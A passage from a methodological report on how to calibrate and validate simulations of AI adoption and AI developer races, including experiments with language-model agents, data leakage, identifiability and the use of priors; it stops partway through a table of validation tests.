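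This is compatible with what Fernández Domingos and Han found. In their race, Unsafe play is faster and pays more in every round, whereas in a patent race, investment costs money, so a player with little hope of winning can save by giving up. Followers in both experiments may have been responding to their incentives. To decide which experiment is closer to AI, a modeller would need to know whether companies that fall behind cut safety work, cut research or leave the race. Lerner found that disk drive makers innovated more when they trailed the leader. This suggests that real companies don't always give up, but it doesn't show whether they cut precautions.

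Experience could change the results too. Kassab and Xie's participants played ten races each and moved closer to the theoretical prediction in the second half of their sessions. Participants in the AI race experiment had only one race, lasting about ten rounds on average, to learn what worked. Executives have much more time and advice, so their choices may follow payoffs more closely, which would mean a higher β.

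The stakes were also small, with a prize worth £2 in an experiment that took about 20 minutes. A company that suffers a serious accident may lose its business, and its staff may object before it takes the risk, but executives can sometimes take risks with other people's money. There is no obvious way to correct the observed 56% for these differences, and we can't be sure whether it should be higher or lower.

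Fernández Domingos and Han list several limitations of their experiment. Real races involve more competitors, as well as uncertain capabilities, regulation and reputations. A setback in their game harms only the player who took the risk, while an AI accident could also harm rivals and the public. They also kept the competition the same in all three groups.

That last limitation affects their main policy advice, to reduce competitive pressure. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without competition. Unsafe also earned at least 1.4 points more than Safe in each round, whatever the rival did, which alone could have led some people to choose it. Adding a group that played for the same round payoffs without a prize would help separate the effect of the prize from that of the payoffs.

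For now, the response to a rival's last move is probably the most useful result for a model of AI developers. A modeller could use it to set a prior that favours a positive effect but allows for zero. The coefficient itself doesn't transfer, because it describes the effect after one round and nobody knows how many months of AI development correspond to a round. Experiments with teams of managers, in which losers also risk a setback, would be a better starting point for the remaining parameters.

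## Checking language-model agents before trusting their races

Experiments with teams of managers would be slow and expensive, so some researchers use large language models to play the companies instead. Given the rules of a race and the role of a developer, a language model can return a move within seconds. Researchers still have to test whether its moves resemble those of people or companies, which requires some changes to the usual ways of checking a simulation.

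### The prompt becomes part of the model

In the small adoption model from the start of this report, a firm's decision depends on p and q. If a language model makes the decision, there is no p or q to estimate. The choice depends instead on the wording of the prompt, the version of the language model, the text-generation settings and the required answer format, so changing any of these changes the simulation.

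According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a central design question is how much behaviour to delegate to language models and how much to code as rules. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that a rule-based agent can respond only in ways its rules allow, whereas small variations in what language-model agents write to each other can change the course of a whole run.

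The prompt can also act as a powerful parameter. Pham and colleagues had language models play the race game from the previous section and added a sentence to the prompt describing the executive's attitude to risk. The rate of Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-seeking of six descriptions than with the most cautious, depending on the model.

A modeller could therefore match almost any observed average by rewording one sentence. This is calibration, even if the modeller thinks of it as writing a good prompt, so it requires held-out data just as tuning q does. Running the simulation with many reasonable prompts also helps. Ten wordings, three model versions and two answer formats make 60 versions of the same simulation. Any forecast should include the spread of their results, because publishing only the version that fits best would hide most of the uncertainty.

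### Can the agents follow the race?

Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether an agent understands the game before interpreting its moves. They first verified the game engine, the program that tracks progress, payoffs and setbacks. The language model only chooses Safe or Unsafe, so its arithmetic mistakes can't corrupt the score, though they can affect its next move.

They then asked one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the race and collected 685 answers. Some questions require only knowledge of the rules, while others require keeping track of a race in progress. For example, a player who has chosen Safe three times and Unsafe twice has moved 6 steps. With a maximum risk of 60%, that player would face a 24% chance of a setback if it won now.

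| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A researcher who asked only about the rules would have concluded that the model understood the game. Showing the model a verified calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%. The model followed the required one-line answer format only 32% of the time, but the program could extract an answer from every response.

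Pham and colleagues also reworded 41 questions without changing their meaning. The answer changed in 12 cases, but only three of those changes made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. All three questions were about the state of the race or its final result. Reversing the order of the answer options made no difference in the seven pairs they tested.

Behaviour in the race was less stable. In one test, agents played 30 races with the normal prompt and 30 with a card that listed the immediate consequences of each move. The agents could have worked out everything on the card from the rules, yet the Unsafe rate was 61% with it and 52% without. The 95% intervals overlap, so the card may have had little effect. Average earnings were almost the same, which suggests that the card did not help the agents play better.

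Another test presented the race through eight different stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, some stories changed behaviour a great deal, in one case by 34 percentage points compared with a neutral description. The stories made no difference when Q meant Safe, even though the game is the same whichever letter stands for which move.

Pham and colleagues treat this result cautiously because they had not fully separated the choice of letters from the order of the repetitions. The model had also failed the accompanying comprehension test, with only 12.5% of its state updates correct. Even so, the paired races show how a small difference can grow, since they all began with the same moves and diverged only once the agents had to react to earlier rounds.

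The audit has two limits. First, it tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is a small model. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but Pham and colleagues did not give the 685-answer test to the seven models they later compared with people, so readers don't know whether those models could follow the race. Second, the audit has no human scores for comparison. Many of the online participants might also have struggled to calculate an expected payoff, so an agent that fails this test could still be a reasonable imitation of a person, although its moves wouldn't be evidence of strategic thinking.

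### Matching the average for the wrong reasons

Pham and colleagues compared 60 sequences of moves from each of seven models with 340 from human participants. The table shows how often each group played Unsafe in the first five rounds. The third column shows how much the random forest from the previous section, trained separately on each group, relied on the rival's last move. The last column uses Pham and colleagues' four types of human player.

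| Players | Unsafe rate | Weight of rival's last move | Share in the most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 52% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 77% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 83% |

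GPT-5.4-nano looks like an excellent substitute for people if we consider only its average Unsafe rate. Its rates at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90% were 58%, 50% and 57%, each within about 6 points of the human rate. A modeller who calibrated to those three averages, as Fernández Domingos and Han did with their evolutionary model, would have little reason to reject it.

Yet the rival's last move, the best predictor of what people did next, did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. The random forest predicted those choices only slightly better than guessing. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fell outside all eleven groups of similar sequences that a clustering algorithm found, while human sequences appeared in every group.

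This difference can change a policy forecast. Two developers that each play Unsafe 70% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move and 40% of the time after a Safe one settle at an Unsafe rate of about 57%. Two developers that ignore their rivals and play Unsafe 57% of the time have the same average. But if a regulator forces one developer in each pair to play Safe, the reactive rival drops to 40%, while the rival that ignores other developers stays at 57%. A model fitted only to the average can't show whether regulating one developer would influence another.

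Claude Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem. It relied on the rival's last move about as much as people did but played Unsafe less than half as often. Pham and colleagues explain that the figure for Claude Opus 5's reliance on the rival's last move is misleading. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Both players in a race behaved this way, so the rival's last move only indicated the risk level. People did not switch so sharply between risk levels.

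Most of the models were also much more uniform than people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a critical review which found that language-model agents tend to converge on an "average persona". In a race, this uniformity could matter more than the average behaviour, because a single unusually reckless or cautious developer can change what all the others do. Mixing several language models would add variety, but the modeller would have to estimate the right mixture from data on people or companies.

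No comparable human data exist for races with more than two players. Pham and colleagues ran 180 such races with two of the models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These figures don't isolate the effect of competition, because the payoffs also change with the number of players. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point per round in the two-player game but loses 0.2 points in the five-player game, which alone might make an agent switch to Unsafe.

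These races are weak evidence that falling behind causes risk-taking. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when last. With the most risk-seeking personas, it played Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%), probably because agents that often play Unsafe move faster and so tend to lead. To test whether position affects behaviour, a researcher would have to place otherwise identical agents at different positions.

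### Three hundred firms and an insurance market

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to study AI adoption instead of a race. It simulated 300 firms that decide whether to buy an AI service and whether to insure against the losses it might cause. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made the decisions and negotiated the contracts. Each run covered 300 days in 100 rounds. The researchers ran the simulation with and without insurance for each of three random seeds, which fix the chance events in a run. With insurance, 84% of firms were using AI at the end, compared with 75% without it, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.3 to 1.3.

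They tested five mechanisms before interpreting these results:

| Mechanism | Result | What the program already ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Firms saw three of the four AI suppliers | All of it |
| Influence of peers | Firms gave AI a higher score when more neighbours used it | Neighbours' adoption lowers the score a firm needs |
| Contract inertia | Firms reviewed contracts only at expiry, and 94–96% of renewals kept the same supplier | The timing |
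| Differences between firms | Traits and industry explained 20% of the remaining variation in scores | Traits change the score a firm needs |
| Spread of panic | Panic moved together across industries only without insurance | Insurance reduces panic |

Passing the attention test is only verification. The high rate of renewal with the same supplier is more informative, since the prompt did not favour the existing supplier. But checking whether that rate matches real firms would require data on how often they switch suppliers.

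The peer-influence test is the most relevant to models of AI diffusion. Yuan and colleagues estimated how a firm's adoption score, which runs from 0 to 1, depends on the share of its neighbours using AI. The coefficients for the three seeds were 0.0134, 0.0173 and 0.0267. All are positive and statistically significant, but the largest is about twice the smallest, and even the largest implies that going from no neighbours using AI to all of them would raise the score by only 0.027. The six runs contain about 180,000 decisions of various kinds, so even weak relationships can be highly significant.

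A firm adopts only if its score exceeds a threshold, which Yuan and colleagues set with their own formula. In the second half of a run, raising neighbours' adoption from zero to 60% lowers the threshold by about 0.12 to 0.15. This built-in effect is at least four times as large as the response they measured in the language model. Because the prompt includes the threshold, the model may also have raised its score partly in response to the formula. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether firms, or even language models, copy each other without being told to.

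The formula also assumes part of the effect of insurance. Without an insurance market, each firm counts its neighbours' adoption at only 80% of its actual level. With one, the discount shrinks as more neighbours buy insurance. This assumption may be reasonable, but some of the 9-point gap in adoption comes from it rather than from the firms' decisions.

Yuan and colleagues compared the simulated adoption curves with known patterns. An S-curve fits the simulated curves far better than a straight line does, as theories of diffusion predict. Digital industries adopted about ten rounds earlier than others. In 61% of the later rounds, large firms were ahead of medium-sized firms, which were ahead of small ones, though in one of the three seeds this order held only 33% of the time. These patterns agree in direction with European statistics, but many other models would produce them too. The threshold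 also falls automatically during the simulation, which helps produce an S-curve.

The comparison leaves out the speed of adoption. Even without insurance, three-quarters of the simulated firms were using AI after 300 days. On the US Census Bureau's broader question, adoption rose by only about 7 percentage points over a slightly longer period. Yuan and colleagues did not fit their model to any real adoption series, so this gap doesn't refute their proposed mechanism, but it does mean the 84% can't be read as a forecast.

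Their most useful test replaced the language model with explicit rules and left the rest of the simulation unchanged:

| Version | Firms using AI | Firms with insurance | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, insurance available | 84% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Language model, no insurance | 75% | None | 4.3 |
| Rules, insurance available | 76% | 41% | 4.7 |

The rule-based firms could buy insurance but had almost exactly the same results as the language-model firms without it. Yuan and colleagues present this as a difference in how the two kinds of agents decide. It also means the main result depends heavily on which kind of agent is used, and nothing in the simulation shows which is closer to real firms. They did not report rule-based runs without insurance, so we can't tell how much insurance helped those firms. Data on which companies buy similar products, such as cyber insurance, could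 help decide between the two versions.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the parameters one group at a time. Insurance raised adoption by 4 to 13 points in all 14 variations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that none of the variations changed the prompt or the language model. Given the results of Pham and colleagues, the prompt and the model would be the first things to vary.

### Critics of simulated societies, and a reply

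Larooij and Törnberg systematically reviewed simulations with language-model agents in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They found that researchers had not adequately addressed validation and called this a key weakness of the field. Language models could make agents more realistic, but Larooij and Törnberg think the models may also make validation harder, because nobody can inspect their decision rule as one can inspect p + q × share, and the results are difficult to standardise and replicate.

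The insurance study illustrates their point. It is unusually well documented, with the exact version of the language model and all the prompts and answers on record, so another team could probably repeat it, but doing so would not show why the firms bought so much insurance.

The best evidence on the other side comes from studies that compare agents with particular people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and built one agent from each interview. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, and matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would match 68% of them.

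*S²-MAS* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues used held-out answers, a much harder test than reproducing an S-curve. Comparing people with themselves sets a fair upper limit for the agents. *InterviewSim* (2026) reports that interview-based agents imitated attitudes much better than agents given only demographic facts, so the interviews seem essential. Larooij and Törnberg's criticism therefore applies to what most researchers have done rather than to what is possible.

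The success may not carry over to AI races. People's answers to opinion surveys are easier to predict than a company's decision whether to delay a product when a rival has just released one. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found that performance depended on the question. On held-out questions from surveys the language model had trained on, its simulated answers were off by 4.5 percentage points in total, compared with 5.1 for an ordinary statistical model. On new questions, it did worse than both systems it was compared with. A modeller should therefore include a simple statistical rule in any such test, because a small gain may not justify the cost and opacity of a language model.

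An equivalent study of AI developers would interview executives, build an agent from each interview and compare the agent's choices with what the executive later did. There are only a few dozen such executives, many of whom would decline, and most of their important decisions are confidential. Managers at ordinary firms would be easier to recruit, so this approach seems more promising for modeling adoption than for modeling races.

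### When the model has read about the outcome

Held-out data are harder to obtain with language models. Suppose a modeller gives agents information about the economy in 2023, lets them decide whether to adopt AI, and compares their choices with adoption figures for 2024 and 2025. If the language model's training text runs to the end of 2025, it may contain those figures, along with thousands of articles about which companies adopted AI and why. A good match could then come from memory. This problem is called data leakage, and telling the agents to pretend it is 2023 does not solve it.

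Leakage can affect mechanisms as well as dates. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that a simulation may reproduce a well-known social pattern because the model has read about it. Textbooks describe S-curves and the fear of falling behind competitors, so simulated firms that show both are weak evidence that real firms behave this way. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the team whose simulation they criticised, argues that leakage alone can't explain how the language models in it developed shared conventions. The team may be right about how language models interact, but someone using the agents to learn about people or companies would still need evidence from people or companies.

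Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the model has certainly not seen. For AI races, a modeller could change the payoffs so that rushing, as in the familiar story, is the wrong choice, for instance by making slower development more profitable. Agents that still rushed would probably be following the story instead of the payoffs. It also helps to use private data, such as the answers of Park's participants, which were presumably not on the internet, although the overall results of the General Social Survey are.

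The safest historical tests use only events that happened after the model's training text ends. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents forecast 330 events from January to March 2026, after all the models' training cutoffs. The agents could search 7.4 million news articles, but only those published by the simulated date. Goel and colleagues stored the articles offline and blocked web access because they had found problems with online search tools' date filters.

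The best agent, GPT-5.5, had the right outcome as its final top answer for 25% of the questions. Its accuracy fell to 18% without the daily news. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) also gives its agents only information available at the time and compares their forecasts with an official series. However, limiting information by date is not enough if the language model's training data already shows how the series continued.

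In a FutureSim experiment, Goel and colleagues let three copies of the same model see the group's average forecast and rewarded them for useful forecasts that differed from it. The copies' forecasts still converged, while those of copies working alone diverged. Agents like these could make a simulated industry look more imitative than a real one.

FutureSim avoids leakage partly by not letting the agents' actions influence events. A race model can't do that, because each developer's move changes what its rivals do next. A modeller could still test one move at a time by giving each agent the real record up to a date, asking what its company will do next, and then replacing the answer with what the company actually did. This would test the individual decisions but not the full simulation, in which errors build up.

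Tests of this kind also have less data to draw on when the modeller upgrades to a language model with more recent training text. Up to early October, about 17 readings of the Census survey are available to test a model whose training text ends in January 2026, but only four or five for one whose text ends in July.

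## What a short and single history can and cannot determine

Models that don't use language-model agents can't leak the outcome through an agent's training data, but there is just as little data to fit them to. The US Census Bureau asked firms its broader question about AI in 24 surveys before changing the wording in October 2026. Only a handful of companies are racing to build frontier AI, and we can observe only one such race. Identifiability is the question of whether such a record could single out one set of parameters or one mechanism.

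### When more data would help

Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, a guide for systems biologists, start with a test that ignores noise. If two sets of parameters θ and θ* give the same output at all times,

f(t, θ) = f(t, θ*) for all t,

then no amount of data on that output can tell them apart. They call this structural unidentifiability. Selection intensity and the number of developers in the race game come close to it. A century of data on the long-run shares of Safe and Unsafe wouldn't separate them, but counting the developers would.

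Parameters that pass this test can still be impossible to estimate precisely in practice. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) gives the usual reasons: observations are finite, noisy and incomplete, and often cover only a short period. A model can then fit the data well while its parameters remain very uncertain.

A model can sometimes forecast well even when the data don't determine a parameter's value. In an example from Preston and colleagues, the output is 1 + 1/θ. A θ of 100 is hard to distinguish from a θ of 200 using data, but the outputs are 1.010 and 1.005, so either value gives a good forecast. But they warn that a parameter with no visible effect in the calibration data can become critical when the modeller forecasts under different conditions.

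### An experiment with a known answer

Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, measured how much data it takes to calibrate a simple agent-based model. They generated data from a model whose parameters they had chosen, then checked whether calibration could recover the parameters and the mechanism.

The model describes households that abandon their homes near a river. Each year, a household's probability of leaving follows the same logistic rule as in the solar panel studies, with

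score = −6 + 20 × flood frequency + 4 × share of neighbouring houses that are vacant.

Flood frequency is the number of floods per year over the previous ten years. A household with no recent floods and no vacant houses nearby has a 0.25% chance of leaving. One flood in ten years raises this to 1.8%, and if half the neighbouring houses are also vacant, it rises to 12%. A vacant house has a 1% chance per year of getting a new occupant.

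This model has four parameters, including the chance of a new occupant. Srikrishnan and Keller compared it with a three-parameter version in which households ignore their neighbours. They fitted both to records of 25, 50 or 100 houses over 10, 25 or 50 years. The records showed either which houses were vacant each year or only how many were vacant.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 houses, each recorded individually | Too little to determine the four parameters, even after 50 years |
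| 50 or 100 houses, each recorded individually | At least strong evidence that neighbours matter, even after 10 years |
| Yearly totals for 50 or 100 houses | Essentially no evidence either way, even after 50 years |

Fifty houses over 10 years provide 500 yearly observations, while 25 houses over 50 years provide 1,250. Only the smaller dataset revealed the influence of neighbours. Part of the reason is probably that a vacant house usually stays vacant for decades, during which it provides no evidence about why people leave. Adding houses also adds locations with different flood risks, which makes it easier to separate the effect of floods from that of neighbours.

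Totals don't show this difference, because twelve vacant houses could be scattered along the riverbank or clustered in one street, and only the second pattern suggests that neighbours matter. With only totals, the posterior for the effect of floods stayed close to the prior even after 50 years of data on 100 houses. Srikrishnan and Keller point out that a modeller who only looked at the simulated curves might still have concluded that the model with neighbours fitted better.

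They calculated the probability of each total with an approximate formula, so a more accurate formula might extract more information from the totals. They also appear to have used only one artificial history, and another could have given somewhat different results. But modellers studying real histories have a harder task, because they don't know that the true rule is among their candidates.

### A race with five developers

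The smallest of these datasets has five times as many agents as a race between five frontier developers. The developers' circumstances also vary less than those of the houses, because a chip shortage or a new law affects most of them in the same month.

Suppose developers play Unsafe 70% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move and 40% of the time after a Safe one, like the reactive developers in the previous section. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 42 decisions following each type of move. Five developers that each make one decision per quarter would make that many in about four years. If the rates were 60% and 50%, collecting enough decisions would take almost 40 years.

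Both figures are optimistic because they treat every decision as independent and assume that someone outside the company can tell whether it was Safe or Unsafe. A researcher could get more decisions by recording each release or safety test separately, but ten decisions by the same executives provide less information than ten decisions by different companies. Including smaller developers would help more, provided they respond to rivals as the leaders do.

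With 25 houses, the model that wrongly left out the effect of neighbours reproduced the number of vacant houses better than the true model did. Similarly, a race model in which developers ignore rivals might give better short-term forecasts than one with a badly estimated response to rivals, even if real developers respond to them.

### Where will AI adoption stop?

In the Census survey, 17.3% of US firms used AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, as Kent Applied tabulates. Suppose adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K, the share of firms that will ever use AI. The ratio

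share / (K − share)

then grows by the same factor every year. For any ceiling above 24.6%, some growth factor makes the curve pass exactly through both readings. The last column of the table shows how far each curve typically misses when refitted to all 24 readings.

| Ceiling | Forecast for October 2027 | Forecast for October 2031 | Typical miss over all 24 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 30% | 0.59 points |
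| 50% | 33% | 48% | 0.48 points |
| 90% | 35% | 75% | 0.45 points |

Ceilings of 30% and 90% fit the two readings equally well. Their forecasts differ by only 7 points for the following year but by 45 points after five years. The ceiling is therefore the kind of parameter that Preston and colleagues warn about.

The readings in between provide some information. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so with a ceiling of 30%, growth should have been slowing throughout the year. Instead, adoption rose by 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks and 4.8 points in the next 24. If the readings' deviations from the curve were independent, the data would be about 500 times as probable under a 90% ceiling as under a 30% ceiling, but only four times as probable as under a 50% ceiling. These ratios are too high because the deviations are not independent. The first six readings are all above the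 fitted 90% curve, most of the middle ones are below it, and the last four are above it.

AI use among small firms later appeared to pause, as it had among large firms in autumn 2025, and a modeller could again have mistaken the pause for a ceiling. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported no significant change in AI use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees. Less than 20% of firms with up to four employees were using AI at that point. By October, these firms' average over six surveys was 23.3%, according to Willison.

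The adoption ceiling also depends on what the modeller counts as adoption, so a prior based on one measure doesn't carry over to another. More than half of the businesses in the payment data that the FRED Blog describes were already paying for AI in September 2026, which rules out a ceiling of 30% on that measure.

Langrené and colleagues cite a 2004 study suggesting that a genetic algorithm combined with least squares gives unbiased estimates of the Bass model's parameters from sales data that end before the peak. A better search can avoid stopping at the wrong parameter values. But unbiased estimates are correct on average over many datasets, so an estimate from the single history of AI adoption could still be wrong.

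Waiting would help more, because by October 2028 the curves with ceilings of 50% and 90% would be at 40% and 46%. But the new wording has restarted the series, and the first two readings since then, 24.2% and 25.0%, do not help determine the ceiling.

### One race out of many possible ones

Suppose developers enter an industry one at a time. The first plays Safe and the second plays Unsafe. Each newcomer after that copies the strategy of a randomly chosen earlier developer and never changes it. Suppose also that 80 of the first 100 newcomers play Safe.

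Now suppose that newcomers ignore each other and play Safe with some fixed probability. Nobody knows this probability, and the modeller's prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of any particular sequence with k Safe choices among n newcomers is then

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The copying industry gives exactly the same formula, so one history can't distinguish between the two explanations, no matter how many newcomers it includes or how carefully someone records the order of their choices.

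The difference would appear only if the industry could start again. If newcomers ignore each other and the fixed probability is about 80%, the share of Safe newcomers will again be close to 80%. If they copy, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A policy that added eight Safe developers at the beginning would raise the expected share of Safe newcomers from 50% to 90% if newcomers copy, but would not change it if they ignore each other.

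A race for frontier AI provides only one history, so the spread of possible outcomes in a model fitted to it comes mostly from the model's own rules. Data on who copied whom would help, as would data from several separate industries.

Path dependence also makes calibration less accurate even when the model is right. Srikrishnan and Keller ran their housing model 100 times with the same parameters, and the number of vacant houses over time differed greatly between runs. Even with individual records of 100 houses over 50 years, the true parameter values had a fairly low posterior density. They attribute this partly to chance events in the history they used.

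*Path dependence and the validation of agent-based spatial models of land use* (Brown, Page and colleagues, 2005) studied validation using a model in which new residents choose where to live, shops follow them, and later residents prefer to live near shops. Brown's *The Challenges of Non-Stationarity, Multi- and Equi-Finality in Validating Land Change Models* reports that the researchers ran the model 30 times with the same settings and treated one run as the truth, so the model was correct by construction. Even so, in the version where residents cared only about distance to shops, the model predicted the developed locations in that run only 1.13 times as well as random placement.

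A true model of the AI race might likewise produce the wrong winner in most of its runs. Conversely, Brown and colleagues warn that a path-dependent model that consistently matches the real land-use map may be overfitted. They recommend separating locations where the model gives the same result in nearly every run from those where the result varies. A modeller could sort forecasts about the AI race in the same way. If most large firms end up using AI in 95% of runs, but each of three AI developers leads in about a third of runs, the modeller should forecast widespread adoption but not which developer will lead.

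This method depends on the model having the right amount of randomness. If a modeller leaves out luck, every outcome will look certain. Brown and colleagues expected path dependence to be stronger where feedback is strong and locations are alike. If the same applies to companies, a race between evenly matched developers would be especially hard to forecast.

### Starting with a simpler model

Srikrishnan and Keller recommend starting with few parameters and adding a mechanism only when the data support it. This assumes that the omitted mechanisms won't matter during the forecast period. In their experiment, the three-parameter model needed less data, but its estimate of the effect of floods included the influence of neighbours. With longer records, it overestimated the number of vacant houses in later years.

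For AI adoption, a model with a single growth rate may be good enough to forecast the next year. A modeller who wants to predict the effect of subsidising some firms needs to include imitation, even though the data provide little information about it. It makes sense to try a range of values for that parameter.

### Informative priors

A prior can rule out parameter values that the data can't. Srikrishnan and Keller advise making priors as informative as the evidence supports, but no more so. Any bias in the prior will carry over to the forecast, and a short record can do little to correct it.

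Suppose the ceiling on AI adoption is either 50% or 90%. One modeller thinks AI will remain a tool for office work and gives the higher ceiling a prior probability of 10%. Another compares AI to email and gives it a prior of 90%. The 24 readings in the record are about four times as likely under the higher ceiling, so its posterior probability is 31% for the first modeller and 97% for the second. Their average forecasts of adoption in October 2031 are 57% and 74%. Both modellers updated correctly on the same data, and almost all of the 17-point difference comes from the analogies behind their priors.

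Priors should also reflect how parameters are related. In the housing model, the estimated effects of floods and neighbours had a correlation of −0.66, because a weaker response to one can compensate for a stronger response to the other. In the adoption model, a lower ceiling requires faster growth to match the record. Separate priors for the ceiling and the growth rate would give weight to combinations that nobody considers plausible.

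### Asking experts about outcomes

Few experts have an opinion about the value of q or β, but many have one about how many firms will use AI in five years. Srikrishnan and Keller suggest probabilistic inversion, which converts such opinions into a distribution over parameters. The modeller draws many parameter sets from a broad prior, runs the model with each, and reweights the sets until the outcomes match the experts' probabilities.

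For example, suppose a model has seven equally likely adoption curves that all pass through the two Census readings, with ceilings from 40% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Only the two lowest curves predict that fewer than half of firms will use AI in October 2031, so the model gives this outcome a probability of 29%. If experts give it 50%, reweighting the curves to match gives the two lowest 25% each and the other five 10% each, which lowers the average forecast from 62% to 56%. Those five keep equal weights because the experts' answer doesn't distinguish among ceilings from 60% to 100%.

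This method assumes that the experts have information that isn't in the data. If they based their answer on the Census series, a modeller who then fits the model to that series counts the same evidence twice. Srikrishnan and Keller see keeping the two sources separate as an advantage of the method, but this is hard to do for AI because experts and modellers read the same surveys.

Experts may also be reliable only over periods too short to be useful here. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of US firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June was in line with that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that a later group of firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. The readings from May to July 2026 were between 19.5% and 21.8%. These six-month forecasts were good, but the curves with ceilings of 30%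 and 90% differ by less than a percentage point over that period, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster knows the ceiling.

### Borrowing from past technologies

Pooling estimates the parameters of several technologies together and treats AI as another member of the group. Langrené and colleagues describe a model by Gatignon and colleagues that does this for countries. Applied to technologies, it would be

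q_i = b₀ + b₁ × Z_i + e_i,

where q_i is the strength of imitation for technology i, Z_i is a characteristic such as its cost, and e_i is the part that the characteristic doesn't explain. The spread of e_i shows how far a new technology might be from its predecessors.

The simplest version averages AI's own estimate with the average of the group. Each is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

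pooled estimate = (own estimate / σ² + group average / τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

Suppose the AI record alone gives an estimated growth rate of 0.9 per year with a standard error σ of 0.4, and the growth rates of past technologies average 0.4 with a standard deviation τ of 0.2. The pooled estimate, which gives AI's own record only 20% of the weight, is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.18.

If a modeller instead chooses only famous successes, which average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the pooled estimate rises to 0.62 and its standard error falls to 0.10. Famous successes resemble each other, so the biased choice makes the forecast look more certain as well as higher. It also leaves AI's own record, which could have corrected the bias, with 6% of the weight.

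Modellers can easily introduce this bias by accident, because the historical records described earlier contain few failures. Langrené and colleagues mention one such failure, the Dvorak keyboard, which was more convenient than the standard one but never spread. Modellers should choose their list of technologies before looking at the growth rates, publish it, and show how the forecast changes when they leave out each one in turn.

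Pooling is harder for races. The races over nuclear weapons, disk drives and protein structures have so little in common that the spread between them would be very wide. A wide spread would be accurate, but the pooled estimate would then depend mostly on the AI record again.

### Reporting every parameter set that fits

A modeller who can't determine a parameter can still publish all the values that are compatible with the data. *Threshold Geometry, Bifurcation, and Data-Driven Analysis of a Vaccination-Treatment Model* (2026) does this for a model of hepatitis B. Searches from different starting points all fitted the data very accurately. The study then fixed one parameter at a time, refitted the others, and recorded how much worse the fit became. The data constrained the model's output strongly but several of the parameters only weakly, so the study describes its calibrated values as representative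 rather than unique.

Statisticians call the resulting curve a profile likelihood. For the ceiling on AI adoption, it is

profile(K) = highest log-likelihood over all other parameters, with K fixed.

A completely flat profile around the maximum is a sign of structural unidentifiability, and a nearly flat one means the data are too weak. With the 24 Census readings, the profile is nearly flat at high ceilings and falls steeply below 40%. If the fitting errors were independent, a standard 95% cut-off would keep every ceiling from about 46% to 100%. Ceilings in that range give forecasts of 32% to 35% for October 2027 and 45% to 80% for October 2031.

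These ranges are more useful than a single best fit because they show that the same record supports a fairly precise forecast one year ahead but a very vague one five years ahead. They are still based on the assumption that adoption follows a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. The ceiling may rise as AI improves and more firms find a use for it, or adoption may fall as firms give it up. To include those possibilities, the modeller has to fit other adoption rules to the same data and report their forecasts too.

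## Testing a fitted model on evidence it has not seen

A modeller who reports every parameter set that fits must still test whether any of them can forecast. The test requires evidence that was not used to build the model, and some kinds of evidence are much harder than others to match by luck or hindsight.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | Example for AI adoption | How a wrong model could pass |
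|---|---|---|
| A pattern the modeller did not fit | Fit total adoption, then check whether large firms adopt first | Many different rules produce the same pattern |
| Withheld groups or places | Fit nine industries, then predict the tenth | All ten follow the same national trend |
| A withheld later period | Fit the first two years, then predict the third | The old trend continues |
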